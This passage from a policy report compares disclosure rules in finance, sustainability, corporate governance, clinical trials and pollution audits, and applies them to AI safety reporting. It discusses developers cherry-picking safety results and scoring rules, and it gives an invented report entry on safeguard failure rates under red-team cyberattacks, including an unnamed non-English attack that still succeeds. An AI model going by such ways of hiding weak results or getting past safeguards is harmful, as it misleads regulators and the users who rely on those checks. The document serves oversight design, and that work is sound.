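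The Commission adopted the standards, with some changes, on 3 July 2026 and published them in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September. Mondaq's *EU Finalizes Streamlined ESRS And New Voluntary Reporting Standard* (2026) puts the final cuts at more than 60 per cent of mandatory data points and more than 70 per cent of all data points. XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* dates their entry into force to 10 November 2026. The standards apply to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027, though companies already covered may use them a year early.

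The number of data points was cut by about 61 per cent, but reporting costs were expected to fall by much less. EFRAG estimated that companies covered by the rules would save an average of 34 per cent of their reporting costs over five years, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). The total saving from 2027 to 2031 would be €3.7 billion, or about €4.7 billion including the companies' suppliers and customers.

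These are forecasts for EFRAG's draft, and nobody has yet measured what the final standards save. The estimate is also one-sided, because EFRAG estimated the savings in money but described what readers would lose mainly in words. It acknowledged that shorter, more flexible descriptions could become more generic and harder to compare. An AI regulator that replaced ten specific questions about safeguards with one general question would run the same risk.

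### When "may disclose" becomes a checklist

The 2023 standards marked voluntary items with the words "may disclose". These items were meant to encourage good practice among companies with more reporting experience. EFRAG says they instead caused significant discussions between companies and their auditors, and that some people read them as a checklist.

The standards also required a company to report important information about its own business that the listed items didn't cover. An auditor checking this could go through the voluntary items and ask why each one was missing, so the company would have to do some work even on items it decided to leave out.

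So some optional items had begun to work like requirements, at least for some companies. EFRAG's account doesn't establish how common this was, and companies that wanted shorter rules had a reason to emphasize it. But the Commission was worried enough about a similar problem that one aim of the reform was to reduce the risk of auditors inadvertently encouraging companies to report unnecessary information.

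In its July 2025 draft, EFRAG moved some of the 270 items into separate guidance, turned a few into instructions on method, and made six mandatory, including total water withdrawals and the number of confirmed corruption incidents. EFRAG argued that the six added no new obligations because companies already had to report on the same subjects. It asked the Commission to keep the guidance out of the law, since companies might otherwise analyse every suggestion in it as a possible extra disclosure.

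EFRAG's text said that a company "is not required to" report information that isn't material. The Commission's final version says it "shall not", except in certain defined circumstances. The EU therefore relies mainly on a materiality test to decide what companies add to the specified items, whereas a two-tier AI rule would let developers choose.

Under a materiality test, developer A would probably have to publish its two bad results, because they could change a customer's decision, but it could leave out some of its seven good ones. That is better than letting A choose which of the nine to publish. But A would still be the first to judge whether its own bad results mattered, and an auditor would need to see all nine to challenge that judgement.

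### The JOBS Act's lighter rules

In 2012, the United States passed the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which reduced disclosure requirements for a new category of "emerging growth companies", then defined as companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. When these companies first sold shares to the public, they could provide two years of audited accounts instead of three and say less about executives' pay. They could keep some of these exemptions for up to five years.

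Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, examined 312 such companies that filed to go public in the first three years. They found no reduction in accounting, legal or underwriting fees. The companies also faced more underpricing, the sale of shares for less than investors turn out to be willing to pay. If a company sells 10 million shares at $20 and they close at $24 on the first day, it could have raised up to $40 million more.

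The greater underpricing appeared only among the larger companies that had just become eligible for lighter disclosure. Very small companies already had similar exemptions before the Act. This makes it more likely that reduced disclosure was responsible, since a general market change would probably have affected both groups. However, companies could choose which exemptions to use, so those that disclosed less may have differed in other ways.

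In *The JOBS Act and Information Uncertainty in IPO Firms*, Barth, Landsman and Taylor (2017) studied how investors responded when companies dropped some previously mandatory disclosures, apparently to keep information from competitors. Uncertainty about the companies increased, and their shares attracted investors who relied more on private information. After going public, the companies disclosed more to reduce the uncertainty.

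The two studies suggest that lighter rules can shift a cost without removing it. The fees stayed the same, and investors' uncertainty seems to have lowered companies' share prices. The later disclosures also suggest that voluntary reporting can replace some of what a law stops requiring.

There is less reason to expect this correction in AI. Investors who know too little about a company can offer less for its shares, but people who might be harmed by a model can't respond to missing information by offering a lower price.

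### Relief by size and over time

Size thresholds are the simplest form of relief. The revised EU law covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, according to *EU* (2026), from the nut and dried-fruit trade body INC. Smaller firms may still get data requests from large customers preparing their own reports. The EU therefore limits what those customers can request from firms with 1,000 employees or fewer, according to Mondaq's *CSRD Simplification Takes Shape* (2026). AI rules could similarly limit what frontier developers request from small companies that supply them with data or testing.

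Revenue shows whether a company can pay for a report, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's model is. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and generous investors could train a model as capable as a much larger company's. The EU's AI Act therefore lets regulators designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. Another option is to ask every frontier developer for the cheap measures and require the expensive tests only from large companies and from smaller ones whose models show dangerous capabilities.

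Phasing in requirements gives companies time to build their systems. While negotiating cuts to its sustainability reporting rules, the EU postponed reporting by two years for large companies that hadn't yet started, according to Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*. But most of the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads happened in about half a year, so a two-year delay in AI reporting could miss a similar change entirely.

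Introducing the measures one at a time would make more sense. A regulator could start with those that Chan and colleagues rank as easiest to collect, and add the harder ones once companies have agreed how to measure them. EFRAG's revisions also let companies with poor data report a metric for only part of their business, if they state the limitations and what they are doing to improve coverage. An AI developer could begin by publishing defect rates for one research team and naming the teams it left out.

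The revised EU standards also let companies omit information that would seriously damage their commercial position. This reduces a burden that thresholds and delays don't address, but it is the easiest form of relief to abuse, because almost any embarrassing safety result could damage a company commercially.

### One report for several authorities

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. A developer could therefore cover much of what different authorities want in one document. Suppose four authorities each want a full report that takes 1,000 hours. Writing them separately would take 4,000 hours. If 800 hours of the work is the same for all four, a common report with a 200-hour supplement for each authority would take 1,600 hours.

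Differences between the laws limit how much reporting work a company can reuse from one to another. The EU rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws don't. Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ, so a developer has to meet the shortest one. The simplest solution is for authorities to agree on definitions first, because two authorities that define "human review" differently will need two figures even if they accept the same form.

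Under mutual acceptance, unlike under a federal law that overrides the states, California could accept a report written for Washington and still ask follow-up questions or sue. SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, if one exists. An authority should accept another's report only if it covers at least as much as its own rules require. Otherwise, developers will prepare the weakest version that any authority accepts.

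The EU's experience also shows that dropping a reporting requirement in one place may not reduce a company's work much if it must still report the same item elsewhere. Some of the EU's new exemptions go further than those in the international sustainability standards, and EFRAG warns companies that follow both to take care.

### Regular reports or a report at each release

California requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model. The timing is convenient because companies already publish system cards then, and customers are deciding whether to use the model. But tying new duties to releases has serious drawbacks.

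Developers are usually in a hurry to release a model. If a report must be ready first, everyone involved will be under pressure to rush it, even if that makes it worse. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to meet the deadline. If the report were due at the end of the quarter instead, they would have time to check a strange result or repeat a test.

The release date is also a poor guide to when risk begins. A company may use a model in its own research for months before the public sees it, and a thief could steal the weights during that time. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved an unreleased model. A law that requires reporting only at release may lead companies and officials to treat everything before release as safe. It could also encourage a developer to keep its best model private, since the developer would then have nothing to report.

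Requiring the report before internal use would cover this period, but it would make the rush worse. Companies train and update internal models continuously, so it would be hard to say which version needed a report, and they would strongly resist revealing products they hadn't announced. A more practical rule would have companies include an unreleased model in the next quarterly report if they had used it for some minimum period and it was considerably more capable than anything on the market. They could wait a few months to publish commercially sensitive details.

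A drawback of quarterly reporting is that a model could be in use for almost three months before anyone outside the company read about it. Until then, outsiders would have to judge it from results for an earlier model. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the safeguards are strong enough for somewhat more capable models than the company has now. It is much riskier if a new model is much more capable than the last.

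The two schedules can be combined. Results that a customer needs before using a particular model belong in a short report at release. Figures about the company, such as its human review rate or its use of computing power, don't depend on a release, so they fit a quarterly schedule. In the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, developers would similarly register a model before deployment and then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Developers could also group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones, so they wouldn't have to repeat nearly the same report for every minor version.

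Quarterly reports would become less useful if AI greatly sped up its own development, because a company might replace a model before the report on it was due. ARI's proposed notices of material changes between filings would help, but the regulator would probably also have to require more frequent reports.

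## Which rules stop a headline figure from hiding gaps?

Even a well-timed report can leave out a developer's worst results. Regulators in other fields have tried to prevent this by requiring companies to give unflattering figures equal space, explain each omission and register tests in advance, and by taking away their choice of auditor. An AI regulator could also change the required measures over time. The evidence is strongest for independent auditing. In a randomised experiment in India, a package of audit reforms made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met pollution limits. Explanations and registers have worked less well, partly because few people acted on the gaps they revealed.

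### Equal prominence and reconciliation

American companies calculate their official profits under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Many also publish their own version, such as "adjusted earnings", which leaves out costs that managers consider unusual. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate these figures, and the SEC did so in *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures*.

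A company that puts its own figure in a filing must present the closest official figure with equal or greater prominence, according to the text in Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)*. It must also publish a reconciliation showing how it got from one figure to the other. Suppose a company with an official loss of $20 million adds back $50 million of restructuring costs and $30 million of pay in shares, then announces adjusted earnings of $60 million. An investor who counts pay in shares as a normal cost can use the reconciliation to work out a figure of $30 million.

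Deloitte's *Appendix G — Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations — Non-GAAP Financial Measures*, which reproduces guidance from SEC staff, lists several ways a company can break the prominence rule, including putting its own figure first, printing it in bold, and calling it "record performance" without describing the official figure just as prominently. In one letter in Deloitte's *3.4 Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics*, the staff told a company to discuss its adjusted earnings after its official results, not before its net loss.

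A figure can mislead even when it is reconciled. The staff say a measure can mislead if it leaves out one-off losses but keeps one-off gains, and that some measures are so misleading that even detailed disclosure wouldn't fix them.

The rules seem to have improved these figures, but companies also adapted. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, found that after the SEC intervened, the costs that companies left out were more likely to be temporary. However, costs labelled "special items" became less likely to be temporary, which suggests that managers had begun moving ordinary costs into that category.

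In an AI safety report, the required headline would serve as the official figure. Suppose a developer's safeguards face 1,000 attacks and 30 get through, a failure rate of 3 per cent. The developer decides that 20 of the successful attacks were unrealistic, removes them and advertises a rate of about 1 per cent (10 of 980). Under the prominence rule, it would have to print the 3 per cent rate alongside and show what it removed. Readers could then ask how many of the 970 unsuccessful attacks were also unrealistic. If 400 were, removing those as well would raise the rate to 1.7 per cent (10 of 580).

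The same rule would have put Astra's 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 next to its 99.9 per cent, with an explanation that the harness had changed. But AI safety has no equivalent of GAAP, so a regulator would first have to define a standard way to calculate each headline figure.

The rule also applies only to figures that a company chooses to publish, so Developer A could comply without disclosing its two bad results. A stricter version would require each developer to publish its worst result on the same subject next to the headline figure.

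### A reason for every omission

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company can leave out an item only if it says so and gives a reason. Britain's Combined Code of Corporate Governance, which ran from 1998 to 2004, applied this rule to matters such as how many independent directors a company should have.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) examined how 245 large non-financial companies responded to eight of the code's provisions. Compliance rose from 77 to 91 per cent over the period, but few of the companies that did not comply explained why in specific terms. In a typical 100 cases, about 90 complied, two gave a specific reason for not complying, six gave a vague one and two gave none.

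Arcot and colleagues counted a reason as specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company. The engineering group BBA met this standard by saying it had appointed three new directors in the past year and wanted the board to settle before choosing a senior one. Reuters did not meet it by saying it considered such an appointment "to be unnecessary at present". Arcot and colleagues didn't judge whether the specific reasons made business sense, so even their count of good explanations may be too high. The journal version of the study, *Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), also reports frequent use of standard explanations.

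Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12 per cent a year more than shares in companies with vague reasons or none, after adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. The comparison didn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so it may overstate the difference. Arcot and colleagues infer that poor explanations were a sign of poor governance and that investors had mostly failed to notice.

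Companies had little reason to improve their explanations, and most repeated the same explanation each year until they complied. The supermarket chain Morrison did not comply with six of the eight provisions and gave poor explanations or none, and shareholders apparently didn't object while it performed well. Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005, after a series of profit warnings.

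Instead of leaving an optional safety metric blank, a developer could just write "withheld for security reasons". A useful explanation would include whether the developer had run the test, on which model, what harm publication could do, and when it expected to publish. SB 53's rule on redactions doesn't require this much detail.

There are few enough frontier developers that a regulator could read every explanation. The British companies in the study departed from the code 1,576 times, far too often for most shareholders to do the same. If five developers each left nine optional measures blank, the regulator would have 45 explanations to read. It could reject the vague ones and require the developer to publish the result or write a better explanation.

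### Tests registered in advance

Comply or explain works only if readers know what a developer could have reported. Medical researchers deal with this by registering each trial before it starts, recording what they will measure and which outcomes will decide whether the treatment works. Without that record, they could measure many things and report only the ones that came out well. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20).

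American law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of these trials, and for 64 per cent when late results are included. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the regulator had not imposed any.

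Ben Goldacre's COMPare project at Oxford checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals for switched outcomes, comparing the published outcomes with those the researchers had specified beforehand. It found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the trials. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 per cent of the main outcomes and added about five others without saying they were new. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

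Registration therefore didn't stop researchers from withholding results or switching outcomes, even at journals with the resources to check, but it let outsiders count how often this happened. Outsiders can't do that for AI safety tests. If developer A had registered its 12 tests, readers would know that two results were missing.

An AI developer would register the model version, the attackers' time and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the score that would cause concern. It could file this confidentially to keep the details from attackers and prevent later accusations that it had changed them. The public would see the list when the results came out.

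This rule would be easier to evade for developers than for medical researchers. A drug trial needs patients and doctors, but a developer can run some AI tests in an afternoon, look at the scores and register only the tests it expects to pass. An auditor with access to computing records could look for runs made before registration. The rule also needs to allow unplanned tests, because a tester who notices strange behaviour should investigate it straight away. The developer could add the new test to the register with a date and a reason, so readers would know it wasn't part of the original plan.

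### Auditors whom the company doesn't choose

A register and a list of explanations can contain false statements, so someone has to check them. The company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

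The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system, and the rest had four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

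Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system. Dust from boilers showed the difference most clearly.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pollutants: readings that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Boiler dust: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Boiler dust: engineers' readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

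"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the dust limit, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policies. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme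 violations, so accurate reports changed behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, and in under 10 per cent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomise when they were introduced. They also warn that the effect could fade over a longer period if the engineers and auditors began to collude. Gujarat was convinced enough to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015.

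The new system made audit reports more accurate but didn't lead more factories to submit them. In the first year, 70 per cent of factories under the new system submitted one, compared with 74 per cent under the old system. In the second year, the shares were 70 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the factories that didn't submit a report had changed their products or closed, but others risked a penalty.

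For AI, a regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a fund, as ARI proposes, then have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Illinois's planned audits would be a natural place to try this. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a model version stays the same, so both teams could test exactly the same thing. The model might still do worse in the second test just because that team's attackers were more skilled, and a bonus for agreement could reward two equally careless teams. It would be better to reward the first team for finding the weaknesses that the second team finds.

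Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and random assignment does little if there are only two or three to choose from. To find missing results, evaluators would also need access to all of a developer's test records, not just those behind its published figures.

### Changing the required measures

If a developer knows the required measures will never change, it can neglect everything else without consequence. A regulator could prevent this by moving some optional measures into the required tier every year or two, or by picking a few at random each quarter and inspecting the results.

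Suppose a regulator randomly draws two of developer A's nine optional measures each quarter. Each draw has a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of the two bad results. If those two results stay bad and unpublished all year, the regulator has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A random draw is also hard for a company to influence, and over time the regulator would learn how often unpublished results are worse than published ones.

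Extra random inspections raised compliance only slightly in Gujarat, though. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate at a group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random. The experiment covered 960 factories, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

This is probably because random visits often went to factories without serious violations. When the regulator chose which factories to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from simulations that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted, so better monitoring would have helped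 it choose.

An AI regulator could use one of its two quarterly draws to follow up a suspicion and make the other at random. Because there are only a few developers, it could inspect all of them every quarter and choose only the measures at random. This design differs from random visits to hundreds of factories, so the Gujarat result may not apply.

The British governance study suggests a test for permanent changes to the required tier. Arcot and colleagues compared how often companies gave a specific reason for departing from a provision with how often they gave none. They argued that little would be lost by making a provision compulsory if nearly all companies already complied and the rest more often gave no reason than a specific one. If four of five developers report a measure and the fifth can't give a specific reason for leaving it out, the regulator has a good case for requiring it.

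This could discourage developers from volunteering new measures, since a popular one might become compulsory. Frequent changes would also make trends harder to follow. A regulator could limit both problems by keeping most of the core fixed and changing one or two measures at a time, with notice.

The evidence for a changing core is much weaker than the evidence for independent auditors. The repeat readings in Gujarat were random, but they were one part of a package of changes. The inspection experiment varied which factories received visits, not which pollutants they had to report. When EFRAG made six voluntary items mandatory, it wasn't testing whether the change would prevent neglect.

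### A model report entry

Here is an invented entry from developer A for one headline indicator, the failure rate of the safeguards meant to stop customers from using its model for cyberattacks.

**Safeguard failure rate, third quarter: 3.0 per cent**

| Line | What developer A reports | Gap it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Four outside specialists spent 300 hours attacking the version that customers use. Developer A registered the test on 1 July, before it began | A half-hearted attack, or a method chosen to suit the result |
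| Denominator | The specialists made 1,050 attacks. The rate leaves out 50 that ended when the software crashed. Of the other 1,000, 30 succeeded | Attempts missing from the count |
| Range under other scoring rules | 1.2 per cent without 18 successful attacks that a later update blocks; 6.2 per cent if 32 partial successes count; 10.7 per cent if every crashed attack counts as well | A flattering choice of scoring rule |
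| Tests run but not reported | Two of four registered tests: attacks in languages other than English, and attacks on the version that staff use | Selection of the best results |
| Reasons for omission | The language test found a method that still works; publication by 31 January, after a fix. The staff test covers an unreleased model; publication at release. The regulator has both results | Silence that readers could mistake for good news |
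| Independent check | An evaluator chosen by the regulator repeated 200 of the attacks without warning. Eight succeeded, compared with six the first time | A false or careless figure |

The range is the most informative line. If the 1,000 attacks are a fair random sample, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 2 and 4 per cent. But the reported rate varies from 1.2 to 10.7 per cent depending on the scoring rule, so a reader who saw only "3.0 per cent" would trust it far too much.

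A bank with many Spanish-speaking users would also learn from the omission lines that the headline figure didn't cover them and that attackers could currently get around the safeguards in at least one other language. It still wouldn't know how often such attacks worked, and it would have to trust that the regulator had read the result and would enforce the January deadline.

The entry counts all 30 successful attacks equally, although 29 might have produced harmless code and one a working attack on a power grid. A line describing the worst success would help, if the developer could write it without giving attackers instructions. Better specialists, or the same ones given more than 300 hours, might also have found a method that succeeded every time.

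No line covers a test that developer A never planned. The regulator could order other tests, but it too would have to think of the danger first. There is no public sign that anyone had planned a test for what happened in the Hugging Face breach.
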